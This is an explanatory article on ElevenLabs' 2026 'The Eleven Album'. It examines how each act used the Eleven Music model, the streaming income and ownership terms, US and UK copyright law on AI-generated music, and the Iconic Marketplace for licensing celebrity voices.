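Minnelli's track put a few spoken phrases over a generated arrangement. The other twelve acts divided the work differently, and most have not explained how. ElevenLabs published statements from only four of them: Garfunkel, Emily Falvey, Michael Feinstein and KondZilla. In its blog post about the album, ElevenLabs wrote that some artists generated music to write over, while others tried new genres or sped up their production, but it did not say which songs were made in which way.

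Making a song involves writing the words and tune, performing them, arranging and recording the backing, and deciding which version to release. Eleven Music can do all of these except the last, so "made with AI" could describe almost any division of labour.

### Art Garfunkel's spoken piece

Garfunkel's track, "Authorship", is a spoken-word piece with gentle piano and the sound of rain, according to eWeek. The words are a passage about his father from his memoir, *What Is It All but Luminous* (2017). The piano is AI-generated, and the rain could also have come from Eleven Music, or from an ordinary recording.

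It is less clear whether Garfunkel recorded the speech himself. In his statement for ElevenLabs, he said the human "remains at the center" and that "my voice plus the technology" opened another door. Both phrases could describe either a recording or a clone he had approved. eWeek reported that Minnelli's representative had confirmed her voice was real, but it had no similar confirmation for Garfunkel.

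An article on Garfunkel's own website suggests that his voice on "Authorship" is synthetic. Art Garfunkel's *The Eleven Album* (2026), posted on the day of the release under the byline "Team", describes the album as the work of AI alone and the final recordings as "computationally generated". Taken literally, that includes the speech on "Authorship". But the article describes every track this way, which contradicts Minnelli's account of hers, and it does not explain how "Authorship" was made. Most of it is general publicity for the album, and the writer may have known little about the recording.

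A clone would have been easy to use. ElevenLabs' *Announcing partnership with Sir Michael Caine to newly launched Iconic Marketplace* advertised Garfunkel's voice when the marketplace opened in November 2025. If the clone was ready by then, ElevenLabs needed only the text of the passage. A real recording would have been nearly as easy. Garfunkel was 84 but still active, and had released an album with his son in November 2024. He had also narrated the audiobook of his memoir, so a producer could have taken the passage from there.

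None of these sources establishes that Garfunkel recorded the vocal himself. A clone is more plausible here than on Minnelli's track, because she denied using one and the article on his site suggests that he did. ElevenLabs could check both vocals for its watermark.

### Emily Falvey's song over a generated backing

Falvey described her method more precisely than anyone else. In the press release, she said that writing over her AI-generated tropical house track was a familiar process in a new form.

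Many pop and dance songs begin with a producer sending a songwriter a backing track, to which the songwriter adds a melody and lyrics, known as the *topline*. Falvey, whom ElevenLabs describes on the album page as a vocalist in electronic music, would know this routine well. For this song, Eleven Music rather than a producer supplied the backing track, and Falvey added the topline.

Falvey's statement doesn't give the song's title, say how many backing tracks she rejected, or name the singer, who was probably Falvey herself. The chords in a backing track limit which notes will fit, and a catchy marimba figure can suggest a tune, so the model may have influenced part of her melody, as a human producer would.

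### Michael Feinstein's argument about choice

Feinstein made his track with Bobby Day, whom he calls his music partner (not the "Rockin' Robin" singer of the same name, who died in 1990). Feinstein said that it "sounds like a traditional dance track" and that he and Day found it more exciting that way. He specializes in the Great American Songbook, so "traditional" could refer to older styles such as the foxtrot or later ones such as disco. He did not give a title or say whether he sings or plays on the track.

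He argued that people who see AI as a threat overlook what it can do "with art direction and guidance". He added, "AI may offer infinite options. Creators have to make the final choices." On this view, a musician can make a song their own by describing what they want, listening to the results and rejecting most of them.

How much control this gives a musician depends on how many choices they make and how detailed those choices are. A musician who asks for four variants of a whole song and keeps one has made a single choice, and the model has generated every note. If they build the song in five sections and choose from four variants of each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible results. Rewriting the instructions between attempts gives them more control. Even so, they are choosing among passages the model generated, while a composer can change any single note.

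People regard record producers' work as creative even when they shape a song through instructions and selection without playing on it, which gives Feinstein's view some support. But the session musicians who carry out those instructions also make creative decisions, and they can receive credit for them. With Eleven Music, their role is filled by a model trained on the work of musicians whom the finished song does not credit.

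Feinstein also said that George Gershwin was always interested in technology. Feinstein spent six years as an assistant to Gershwin's brother and lyricist, Ira. George Gershwin made over a hundred rolls for player pianos, which reproduce a performance from holes punched in paper. Garfunkel made a similar comparison with microphones and multitrack recording.

These examples show that musicians have often welcomed new machines, but Eleven Music differs from the earlier ones because it generates the notes. A piano roll plays notes that a musician or an editor has already chosen, and a microphone captures a performance. A closer precedent is the home keyboard with automatic accompaniment, which adds drums, bass and chords to a player's tune, though only from a fixed set of patterns.

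### KondZilla's change of genre and Demitri Lerios's instrumental

KondZilla used the model to move from one genre to another, saying he had experimented with elements of Brazilian funk and "translated our aesthetics into an English trap/R&B track". That track is evidently "She got that fire", the KondZilla song that Mashable named in its review. Brazilian funk developed in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro in the 1980s and sounds little like American funk. It sets rapped or chanted Portuguese vocals against a hard, syncopated drum pattern. Trap is a style of American hip-hop with deep bass and rapid hi-hats.

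If KondZilla had only the public version of the model, he could not upload a funk rhythm for it to follow and had to describe one in words. He did not say who wrote the English lyrics or whether a person sings them.

He praised the quality of the result but added that, as the technology evolves, he would be excited to create "a full Brazilian funk track with our identity". This suggests that the model could not yet produce Brazilian funk to a specialist's standard, but one sentence in a promotional statement is weak evidence, and KondZilla may simply have wanted an English song for an international audience. Such a limitation would be unsurprising, because models usually do best with styles that are common in their training data. The first version of Eleven Music seems to have learned from production music, where Brazilian funk is probably rare. Meta's researchers warned that their model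 MusicGen did not perform equally well across musical styles and cultures.

Demitri Lerios probably had an easier task. He composes for film and television, and his track is an instrumental that Mashable thought could pass for an ordinary film score. Production libraries contain a lot of music like this, so the model had probably learned from many similar pieces.

Mashable called the track "co-created with generative AI" but did not explain how Lerios used the model to compose it. He may have edited music that the model generated, or written a theme and combined it with generated parts. If he wrote a theme, he probably added it in ordinary recording software, for the same reason that KondZilla had to rely on words.

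### Who makes Angelbaby and Kai

ElevenLabs describes both Angelbaby and Kai as AI music artists in its press release, but software did not write Angelbaby's earlier songs.

Angelbaby is a cartoon rabbit with leopard-print fur and a pierced nose, developed by the company Hume. David Beiner, who had worked in branding, founded Hume with Jay Stolar, a songwriter whose clients included Demi Lovato. Fast Company Middle East's *CAA is betting that this rapping metaverse rabbit is the future* describes how they made him. They wrote a backstory about a musician who escapes from a censored future, and Stolar and a team of eight spent five days developing the songs. In September 2021 they bought the rabbit's image from a collection of 10,000 digital rabbits. Hume's artists then animated him for concerts, taking particular care with his eyes so that he would seem to look at the audience.

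At the time of that 2023 profile, Hume's core music team consisted of three songwriters and two producers. Hume owned the copyright in the songs, paid the writers in advance and also gave them a share of the royalties. TCG Crypto's *Metaverse Killed the Video Star*, an article by one of Hume's investors, also lists vocalists among the staff behind Hume's characters.

Hume also let fans who owned its digital tokens vote on what to release. They had chosen two of Angelbaby's singles by the time of a 2023 Music Business Worldwide interview, *After raising $11.7m, Web3 and virtual artist company HUME hires Adrian Karvinen*. If choosing is part of making a song, as Feinstein argues, these voters deserve some of the credit for Angelbaby's career.

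Angelbaby therefore began much as Gorillaz did, as a cartoon performer with human musicians behind him. Hume may have changed its methods by January 2026. The title of Angelbaby's track on the album is not known, nor is how much of it Eleven Music generated.

Kai, who releases music as kai.wav, is harder to trace. *kai.wav*, his profile on Beatport, an online music store for DJs, describes him as an "Anime DJ" who is "not even human". In his fictional biography, he starts producing music after finding his late father's record collection. His music combines house with *samples*, or short excerpts, of old soul and funk recordings.

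Magnetic Magazine's *The Rise of kai.wav and Anime House Music* (2024) traces Kai's debut to a direct message in which he sent the Norwegian producer Matoma a remix of Matoma's song "The Power". Matoma made it the main track on an EP of remixes. Neither profile names the person or team who presumably made the remix and sent the message. The profiles don't mention generative AI, so Kai's earlier music may also have been largely human work.

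Mashable gives the title of Kai's track as "Uno, Dos, Tres". Whoever makes his music could have built it around samples as before, or had Eleven Music generate something that sounds like an old soul record. The second method would not require permission for a sample. A listener can't reliably tell which method Kai's maker used without a description of the session.

### Five acts with little information

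King Willonius's earlier work gives some idea of how he uses AI. In 2024, during a feud between the rappers Drake and Kendrick Lamar, Willonius (Willonius Hatcher) made "BBL Drizzy". He wrote the comic lyrics and used Udio, a rival of Eleven Music, to generate the soul-style music and singing. The producer Metro Boomin then sampled the song for a beat and invited people to rap over it. If Hatcher worked the same way on The Eleven Album, he wrote the lyrics and the model generated nearly everything listeners hear. But ElevenLabs describes him as a vocalist as well as a songwriter, so he may perform on the album.

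In its announcements, ElevenLabs describes the careers of IAMSU!, Patrick Patrikios and Sunsetto but does not explain how they used the model. IAMSU! has worked with the rappers E-40 and Too $hort, and Sunsetto mixes indie pop with electronic music.

In January ElevenLabs named "your big break" and "BIG MACHINE" as Sunsetto's best-known songs. The later album page instead lists "DONT LEAVE ME BEHIND" and "on the side". One of the newer titles could be the album track, but ElevenLabs does not say so.

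How Chris Lyons used the model is similarly unclear. In the press release, ElevenLabs credited him with a blend of hip-hop and "meditative frequencies", while the album page mentions "frequency music", Afro house and amapiano, a South African relative of house music. "Frequency music" usually means music based on particular tones that its makers consider calming or healing. These phrases describe his general style, not what he asked Eleven Music to do.

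Andreessen Horowitz, where Lyons is a general partner, significantly increased its stake in ElevenLabs in February 2026, weeks after the album's release, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*. The firm therefore stood to gain if the album made Eleven Music more popular. Lyons may also have had musical reasons to take part, but his choice is weaker evidence than Falvey's that working musicians want to use the model.

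### Wholly generated songs and soundalikes

Billboard gave the broadest account of how the work was divided. According to Consequence's summary of that account, soundalikes of consenting famous people appeared on some of the entirely AI-generated songs, not on those where songwriters worked over a backing track. The summary does not give the number of songs in either group.

Someone still has to write the prompt and choose the result for an "entirely AI-generated" song, so a song could fit both Billboard's description and Feinstein's idea of direction and choice.

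Minnelli, Garfunkel and Feinstein are the three acts best known for their voices, and Minnelli has denied that hers is synthetic. *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*, the current catalogue of ElevenLabs' marketplace, includes Garfunkel and Feinstein. Feinstein was not among the names ElevenLabs announced in November 2025, so he probably joined later.

"Authorship" is the track most likely to use a soundalike, because it is spoken-word and the marketplace advertises voices for turning text into speech. A singing soundalike would have been harder to make, since the rules for Eleven Music forbid users to name an artist in a prompt, although ElevenLabs could have given the album's artists special tools. It is also possible that one of the acts used the voice of a celebrity not credited on the album, or that Billboard described a plan that later changed.

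Song credits could eventually fill some of these gaps. NBC News reported that in autumn 2025 Spotify announced plans for clearer AI disclosures in its credits. The industry standard behind these disclosures distinguishes AI vocals from AI instruments, which would settle the main question about Garfunkel's track. But Spotify relies on artists and their distributors to supply the information.

In the table, "unknown" marks details missing from both ElevenLabs' announcements and the press coverage.

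| Act and track | Human part | AI part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art Garfunkel, "Authorship" | Text from his memoir; unknown whether he recorded the speech | Piano; possibly the voice | eWeek, Art Garfunkel |
| Emily Falvey, title unknown | Song written over the backing; probably the vocal | Tropical house backing | ElevenLabs |
| Michael Feinstein with Bobby Day, title unknown | Direction and final choices; performance unknown | Musical options for a dance track; exact share unknown | ElevenLabs |
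| KondZilla, "She got that fire" | Ideas from Brazilian funk; lyrics and vocal unknown | Help with the trap and R&B version; exact share unknown | ElevenLabs, Mashable |
| Demitri Lerios, title unknown | Unknown share of an instrumental | Unknown share of an instrumental | Mashable |
| Kai, "Uno, Dos, Tres" | Unknown; maker not named | Unknown | Mashable, Beatport |
| Angelbaby, title unknown | Unknown; Hume's writers and producers made earlier songs | Unknown | Fast Company Middle East |
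| King Willonius, title unknown | Unknown | Unknown | ElevenLabs |
| IAMSU!, title unknown | Unknown | Unknown | ElevenLabs |
| Patrick Patrikios, title unknown | Unknown | Unknown | ElevenLabs |
| Sunsetto, title unknown | Unknown | Unknown | ElevenLabs |
| Chris Lyons, title unknown | Unknown | Unknown | ElevenLabs |

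## Who owns the songs and who gets paid

The contracts between ElevenLabs and the thirteen acts are private. The best public evidence of their terms is one sentence in the January press release, in which ElevenLabs said that the artists "retain full ownership of their work" and receive all streaming revenue because they released the tracks through their own streaming channels. BroadwayWorld repeated these terms, attributing them to the company. Minnelli praised the project for respecting "the artist's ownership" but gave no details.

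### What ElevenLabs did not announce

ElevenLabs did not disclose whether it paid the artists to take part. The promised streaming revenue could be in addition to a fee or instead of one.

ElevenLabs also did not explain who paid for recording, mixing and promotion, or how an act shares its income with collaborators such as Feinstein's partner Bobby Day. The artists must have given the company some kind of licence, because it played the songs on its own website and used them to advertise its model. The licence's duration is not public, and neither is whether it lets ElevenLabs train future models on the tracks. It is also unclear whether plays on the ElevenLabs site earned the artists anything, which mattered most for Minnelli because her song was at first available there but not on Spotify.

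Justine Bateman, the filmmaker who criticised the album in Mashable, assumed that the artists received fees. She argued that nobody legitimate in the business works with AI companies for free, "so they pay these people a lot of money," and described the payments as marketing aimed at people outside the creative professions. She offered no figure, contract or inside source. Mashable printed no reply from ElevenLabs on this point, although it had been in contact with a spokesperson.

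Her guess is plausible for Minnelli and Garfunkel. ElevenLabs used their names to sell a product, and celebrities usually charge for that. Both were already on the company's voice marketplace, so any payment for the album could have been part of a wider deal. The guess is less convincing if applied to all thirteen acts. A songwriter like Falvey might have taken part for the publicity, Minnelli had a memoir to promote, and Lyons's firm owned part of ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs likely paid at least the biggest names a fee, though this is unproven, and a fee would not contradict the announced ownership terms.

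### What 100,000 streams pay

Streaming services do not pay a fixed price per play. Spotify sets aside part of its revenue and divides it according to each recording's share of the streams. In simplified form:

payment = pool × (streams of the track ÷ streams of all tracks)

Suppose the pool is $4 million and listeners play 1 billion tracks. A song with 100,000 streams then earns $400, or $0.004 per stream. These inputs are invented, but the result is in the middle of the range that musicians and distributors often quote for Spotify, roughly $0.003 to $0.005. That range is an unofficial estimate, and the actual rate varies with the listener's country and type of subscription.

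At those rates, 100,000 streams would bring the owner of the recording between $300 and $500. The artist may not keep all of it. If a distributor took 15% of a $400 payment, $340 would remain, and two collaborators who split that equally would get $170 each. Songwriters earn separate royalties for the composition. These are usually a quarter of the total, so the same streams would add about $130.

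Since 2024, Spotify has paid nothing for a recording with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. ASCAP and BMI, which collect performance royalties for American songwriters, accept songs made partly with AI but not songs generated entirely by AI. An entirely generated track on the album might therefore have nobody to collect those royalties.

If each of the thirteen tracks reached 100,000 streams, the recordings would earn about $5,200 in total. Angelbaby would earn about $1,600 if each of the 400,000 monthly listeners that ElevenLabs advertised played the track once. For a company valued in the billions, leaving this income to the artists was a small concession. A hypothetical participation fee of $10,000 would equal the income from 2.5 million streams. For the famous acts, an undisclosed fee could easily have been worth more than the streaming income.

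### What an ordinary user gets

A paying customer can get the same streaming terms. ElevenLabs' *Music Terms*, last updated on 9 October 2026, say that, between users and the company, users hold "any and all rights" in the music they generate. The terms require no royalty on streaming income. ElevenLabs' Sophia Noel made a stronger claim when the album came out, telling NBC News that users own the music they create "entirely".

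Users on ElevenLabs' Free and Starter plans may not put generated music on streaming services, either directly or through a distributor, but users on the Creator plan and above may. The *Eleven Music v1 Terms*, dated 25 November 2025 and in force when the album came out, had the same streaming rule but allowed far fewer other uses.

| Plan | Release on streaming services | Other uses in January 2026 | Other uses in October 2026 |
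|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | None | Any except film, TV, radio and larger games, but no downloads |
| Starter | No | Unpaid social media posts, lyric videos and self-promotion | Any except film, TV, radio and larger games |
| Creator | Yes | Same as Starter | Same as Starter |
| Pro | Yes | Also independent games, and podcasts and videos without sponsors | Same as Starter |
| Scale and Business | Yes | Also online advertising, corporate communications and public playback | Same as Starter |
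| Enterprise | Yes (by negotiation in January) | By negotiation | Any, though a "Lite" version keeps the Starter exceptions |

The entry for the Free plan conflicts with ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)*, the general agreement for customers outside Europe, which limits free users to non-commercial purposes. Terms for a particular service override that agreement where they conflict, so the more permissive music rule probably applies. That rule has little practical value, since free users cannot download their songs.

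Someone who made a song on the Starter plan can release it by upgrading to Creator, because the new plan's rights cover everything already in the account. A user who then downgrades keeps the Creator rights to songs made before the downgrade.

In January 2026, ElevenLabs' Creator plan let subscribers put a song on Spotify but not press it on vinyl, license it for an advertisement or play it in public. Every plan with a published price also required a credit such as "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs". Only the Free plan requires one now. ElevenLabs announced "full authorship and commercial rights" for the album's artists without mentioning these limits. Either the artists had a separate agreement with broader rights, or ElevenLabs promised more than its standard terms allowed.

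Under the general agreement, customers also give ElevenLabs a perpetual, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to use what they upload and generate, including to improve its services and develop new ones. ElevenLabs can pass that licence on to others. Customers can opt out of having their material used for training, but this does not undo earlier uses. ElevenLabs promises not to sell a customer's voice as a standalone product without permission. If the album's artists accepted the same clause, they would still own their songs, but ElevenLabs could use the songs in many ways without paying again.

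The wording for European and British customers was more cautious. In the July 2024 version of ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)*, customers license the output only "to the extent you own or acquire" rights in it, which allows for the possibility that they own none.

ElevenLabs described the model's music as "rights-cleared" in the album's press release, but under the current music terms, users are responsible for checking that a song is clear to use before they publish it.

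### Why a contract cannot create copyright

Copyright law gives the author of an original work rights that bind everyone, not only those who agree to a contract. ElevenLabs can promise not to claim a customer's song and can transfer any rights it has. But if the law recognises no author for a generated piano part, ElevenLabs has no copyright in that part to transfer.

A Creator subscriber might type a prompt, release the resulting track unchanged, and later find it in a stranger's film. The stranger never accepted ElevenLabs' terms, so the subscriber cannot enforce those terms against them and would need a copyright to stop the film. If the subscriber has no copyright, the stranger may be free to use the track in a film, even though the subscriber's own plan forbids the subscriber from doing so.

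The track can still earn money without copyright. Streaming services pay whoever supplies a recording, under contracts with distributors, and do not usually check how each part was composed. Weak copyright becomes a problem when someone copies the song, or when a company that wants to license it asks which rights it would get.

### Human authorship in American law

American copyright requires a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applied that rule to generative AI and concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result to be its author. People keep the copyright in their own writing, melodies and other contributions when those are perceptible in the finished work. They can also get protection by creatively arranging or modifying generated material, but the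 Office decides each case on its facts.

The Copyright Office objects to prompts as a basis for copyright partly because they express ideas, which copyright does not protect, and partly because the model fills in so much that the same prompt can produce different songs. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Can AI-generated content be copyrighted?*, repeated prompting does not solve this because the Office does not regard picking one output as a creative act in itself. The Office borrowed a comparison with a shopper who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. The shopper did not create the painting by knowing what to look for.

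This weakens Feinstein's argument that creators make the final choices. If he and Day asked for several complete dance tracks and kept the best, the Office probably wouldn't regard them as the authors. If they cut up several generated tracks and rearranged the pieces, they could own that arrangement, though not the generated sounds in it. The Office said it might reach a different conclusion if future tools give users more control. A user could argue that a detailed composition plan already gives them that control, but the model still determines the notes.

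The rule favours Falvey because her method closely matches an example in Musicologize's *Can I Copyright a Song I Made with AI?*, where a person writes the lyrics and main melody over a backing track from Suno. The writer can register the song, but the registration covers only the words and tune, not the backing. A stranger could reuse Falvey's tropical house backing track without her melody, provided the model generated all of that track.

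Minnelli's position is weaker. Copyright does not normally protect titles and short phrases, so she probably can't stop another singer from saying "All eyes on you". She or her producers can own the recording of her voice, if it is her voice, and perhaps how they edited the song together. Most of what listeners hear is the arrangement, which may belong to nobody if Eleven Music generated it from prompts. In that case, the ownership she praised may cover little of the song.

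King Willonius has already made money from the lyrics he wrote for an AI song, "BBL Drizzy". In 2024 the rapper Sexyy Red and Drake used the song in "U My Everything". According to Fortune (2024), their lawyers had to clear the lyrics because Willonius had written them himself. He received an advance and a share of the publishing profits, though his lawyers would not disclose the amount. Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told the magazine that anyone could sample an entirely AI-generated song for free.

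Courts have settled only part of this. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) traces the main case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, to 2018, when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and named his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, a federal judge upheld the refusal in 2023, and the appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed in March 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which ended Thaler's claim but did not endorse the lower courts' reasoning.

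In *Thaler*, the appeals court held that a machine cannot be the author. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* points out that the court left open whether a person who makes and uses an AI system can be the author of its output. That question matters more to the thirteen acts than the ruling does, because none of them needs to name Eleven Music as an author.

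Another case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, raises this question directly. Jason Allen won an art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture made using Midjourney, an image generator. His court filings describe more than 100 hours of refining prompts and choosing among hundreds of images, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Allen argues that this work made him the author. In a brief dated 16 January 2026, five days before the album came out, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) called the image that Midjourney produced "machine-made" and "not copyrightable", and described Allen's later edits as modest. The federal court in Colorado had not ruled by 7 July 2026. A win for Allen would help musicians who spend many hours directing a model, but probably not those who accept an early result.

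### Computer-generated works in Britain

British law is more generous in theory. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a musical work can have copyright for 50 years even if a computer generated it without a human author. The law treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for the work's creation as its author. For a generated piano piece, that could be the musician who wrote the prompt or the company that built the model. ElevenLabs' agreement to leave the rights with its users would help a musician in a dispute with the company.

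Lawyers disagree about whether such a work can be original enough to qualify. In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation that included a proposal to abolish the rule, but it was still law when the album came out. The producer gets the copyright in a sound recording, whether or not anyone composed the music. A British musician could therefore have a claim to a generated recording that would probably fail in the United States.

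### "Authorship", layer by layer

The table shows how American law would treat Garfunkel's spoken-word track if Eleven Music made the piano part from a prompt, with no human melody to follow.

| Layer | Who probably holds a right | What a stranger could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Memoir text | Garfunkel, subject to his contract with the book's publisher | The facts and ideas, and short quotations where fair use allows |
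| Spoken performance, if he recorded it | Garfunkel or whoever produced the recording | Nothing substantial from the recording without permission |
| Spoken performance, if a clone read the text | Probably nobody in the sound of the reading; the text keeps its copyright | Little in practice, because a copy would include the text |
| Piano composition | Probably nobody | The melody, chords and rhythm |
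| Piano recording | Probably nobody | The sound itself, if separated from the speech |
| Selection and mixing | Whoever made the creative choices, or their employer | The general idea of speech over piano and rain, but not this particular combination |

The text is the best-protected part of the track, and Garfunkel wrote it before Eleven Music existed. His publisher may share control of it, because book contracts often include audio rights. If the producer took the speech from the memoir's audiobook, the publisher may own that recording too.

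The performance is harder to judge because it's unclear whether Garfunkel recorded it. Synthetic sound does not by itself rule out copyright protection. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) used Randy Travis's song "Where That Came From" as an example of AI assisting a human creator. Travis, a country singer, has limited speech after a stroke. Another singer recorded the vocal and software made it sound like Travis, so people still shaped the performance. By then the Office had registered more than a thousand works whose applicants had disclosed AI-generated material and left it out of their claims.

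If a voice clone read Garfunkel's text with no human performance to follow, most of the pauses and emphasis would come from the model, so his case for copyright in the reading would be much weaker than Travis's. A stranger who reposted the speech would still be copying the memoir. Using the voice in an advertisement could also break state laws, separate from copyright, that protect a person's voice and identity.

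The piano part has the least copyright protection. Anyone could write down its melody and perform it, or build a new song on its chords. If Garfunkel or a producer wrote the melody, or substantially changed the generated notes, that person could own what they contributed. Neither Garfunkel nor ElevenLabs has described the session in enough detail to tell.

Whoever combined the speech, piano and rain may also have a narrow copyright in the result. Deciding where in the music a sentence begins, or when the rain fades, can be creative, but turning down the piano so listeners can hear the words probably isn't. This copyright would not stop someone else from reading their own memoir over the same piano part.

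Taking the piano recording itself would be legally simple but technically awkward. The stranger could copy any passage without speech directly, though the rain might still be audible, and someone could own that sound if it came from an ordinary recording. Elsewhere the stranger would need software to separate the piano from Garfunkel's words, and traces of the protected speech could remain in the file.

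## How the Iconic Marketplace licenses a famous voice

Copyright can protect a song but not the sound of the voice that sings it. ElevenLabs licenses famous voices separately through the Iconic Marketplace, which it used the album to promote. ElevenLabs wrote in its press release that several of the album's artists "will also join" the marketplace, and in its blog post that several "are on" it. Both can be true, since Minnelli and Garfunkel had been in the catalogue since November 2025 and Feinstein seems to have joined later.

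According to both announcements, artists can license their "voice, style, or musical identity", which goes beyond speech. With a speech licence, an advertiser could use a copy of Garfunkel's voice to read a slogan. A licence for his musical identity might let a game studio generate a new song in his manner and release it under his name. ElevenLabs did not define the phrase or give an example.

The closest ElevenLabs has come to licensing a person's musical style was a May 2026 deal with the company that owns the rights to Stan Lee, the Marvel Comics writer who died in 2018. Besides Lee's voice, ElevenLabs released two musical styles "inspired by Stan Lee", called Superhero Swells and Retro Hero Fanfare, which any user can apply without asking permission. Lee was not a musician, so the deal put his name on the music rather than licensing a style of his own.

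### One licence, from request to recording

Suppose a documentary maker wants the physicist Richard Feynman's voice to read some of his letters. They find Feynman in the catalogue and send a request describing the film's format, purpose and audience, and how it would use the voice. Whoever controls Feynman's rights then considers the film's content and whether it suits his image, and can refuse. ElevenLabs accepts requests from independent creators as well as from businesses, studios and agencies.

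If the rights holder accepts, the two sides agree on how, where and for how long the voice may be used. The film-maker contracts with the rights holder, and ElevenLabs acts as broker and technical supplier. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices* compares the process to a talent agency and reports that both sides must sign before anyone generates audio. The film-maker can then type the letters into ElevenLabs' text-to-speech software, adjust the delivery and choose among several readings. ElevenLabs may also help with production if the agreement includes this. The voice licence would not cover the letters, which have their own copyright.

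ElevenLabs does not publish the marketplace's prices, minimum fees or the share it keeps. It told artists in the album's press release that they could earn "recurring revenue", which could mean royalties, renewals or a series of separate fees. The company does publish the reward terms for its ordinary Voice Library, where users share clones of their own voices and earn money when paying subscribers use them. Music Business Worldwide reported that those rewards had come to more than $11 million, but that total does not show what Michael Caine or Judy Garland's estate earns from the marketplace.

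Each contract also sets its own time limits. On the Swedish version of the marketplace page, *Licensiera legendariska röster*, ElevenLabs promises that every approval includes commercial rights regardless of channel. The English page limits those rights to what the agreement defines, which is more believable because the parties negotiate each use individually.

It is unclear whether rights holders approve each script. ElevenLabs says the talent or estate approves "every use", but the procedure it describes is approval of a project. A customer who generates the speech could change the words afterwards, and the rights holder would see the final script only if the contract required it. According to AI CERTs' *Celebrity Voice Licensing*, buyers submit scripts, approval takes 72 hours on average, and ElevenLabs promises clauses that let rights holders revoke permission. The article gives no source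 for these claims and promotes AI CERTs' own training certificate. The 72-hour average also fits poorly with ElevenLabs' warning that requests for high-profile people can take several weeks or longer.

### Who is in the catalogue

The marketplace opened on 11 November 2025 with 28 voices. Weatherbed's *ElevenLabs’ new AI marketplace lets brands use famous voices for ads* lists them all, including Caine, the poet Maya Angelou, the baseball player Babe Ruth and the mathematician Alan Turing. ElevenLabs worked with agencies, including CMG Worldwide, which could bring in several dead celebrities at once.

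A year later the catalogue had 39 names, but only 15 of the original 28 were among them.

| Group | At launch | Of those, still listed in November 2026 | Added since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainers and broadcasters | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Athletes | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Writers, scientists and other historical figures | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Hasbro characters | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 28 | 15 | 24 |

Minnelli, Turing, Mark Twain, Burt Reynolds, the aviator Amelia Earhart and all eight athletes are no longer listed. ElevenLabs gives no reason on the page. The athletes are unlikely to have withdrawn separately, so an agreement covering several of them may have ended, or ElevenLabs may have dropped the category because few companies asked for it. Minnelli could have left because of the dispute over her voice, but her absence is weak evidence of that because twelve other names are also missing.

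The new names include David Hasselhoff, Bing Crosby and Roger Moore. Several others are famous in Latin America: the Cuban singer Celia Cruz, the Brazilian newsreader Cid Moreira and the Mexican actor Enrique Rocha. Cruz's voice is available in English and Spanish. ElevenLabs added Stan Lee's voice on 27 May 2026, according to CFJC Today's *ElevenLabs Licenses Stan Lee’s Voice, Likeness For AI Commercial Use* (2026). The deal also covers his image. Users can put it into comic-book pictures for personal use, but companies need a separate licence.

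A week later the toy company Hasbro began licensing characters such as Megatron, the villain of *Transformers*, and Mr. Potato Head. Axios' *Hasbro to license AI versions of Mr. Potato Head, other characters* (2026) reported that Hasbro would offer them to businesses for uses such as greeting shoppers or entertaining callers on hold, and was not aiming them at children under 13. Hasbro reviews every deal, and its rules also govern how a character thinks and interacts, because a customer may build one that holds conversations instead of reading a fixed script.

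Licensing a character's voice involves the actor as well as the company that owns the character. Hasbro brought Frank Welker, the voice of Megatron since 1984, back into the studio. The suspects in the board game Clue had no single well-known voice, and Hasbro cast new actors for them. ElevenLabs built the voice models from new recordings and archive material. Hasbro's chief executive, Chris Cocks, told Axios that the approach gives voice talent "a meaningful seat at the table", but neither company has announced what the actors earn or whether they can refuse a customer Hasbro accepts.

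Other voice actors may lose work to licensed voices. Accarrino, in *ElevenLabs Launches AI Voice Licensing Marketplace*, argues that consent solves the ethical problem but not the economic one. A synthetic voice costs pennies per use, he writes, while a human actor costs hundreds or thousands of dollars per session, and in July 2025 the American broadcaster Saga Communications replaced the voice-over talent at all 113 of its radio stations with AI. His price comparison fits cheap, anonymous voices better than famous ones. A station that wants Caine's voice must negotiate a fee and may wait weeks, so the Voice Library is probably the more serious competitor for most working actors.

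### Clones and reconstructions

To clone a voice, a developer gives a speech model recordings of one person, and the model learns the features that make the voice recognisable, such as pitch, accent and rhythm. A rough copy requires at least 20 to 30 seconds of audio, according to PYMNTS, citing the World Economic Forum. Longer and cleaner recordings give the model more examples of how the person asks a question, tells a joke or pronounces a rare sound.

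A living person can record whatever is missing and reject a copy that sounds wrong, but for a dead person the developer has only the surviving recordings. These can still be plentiful. ElevenLabs made Lee's clone from professional recordings, and Garland and John Wayne left hours of film dialogue. Thomas Edison's voice is harder to clone because early phonographs captured little of the high-pitched sound that distinguishes an "s" from an "f". The software has to fill in that sound, so a *reconstruction* of this kind is partly an estimate of how the person would have sounded on a modern microphone.

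The Decoder reported that ElevenLabs recreated Edison, Twain and Turing from archival recordings. Recordings of Edison exist, but none of Twain or Turing is known to survive. Twain dictated part of a novel into a phonograph in 1891, but the cylinders are lost, and the BBC did not keep Turing's radio talks. ElevenLabs may have worked from written descriptions, from speakers with similar accents or, for Twain, from a surviving imitation by the actor William Gillette, who knew him. Nobody can check these two voices against the originals, so customers who licensed Twain were buying a plausible voice and the right to call it his. Weatherbed similarly wrote that most people would not recognise what such figures sounded like.

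### Consent checks and watermarks

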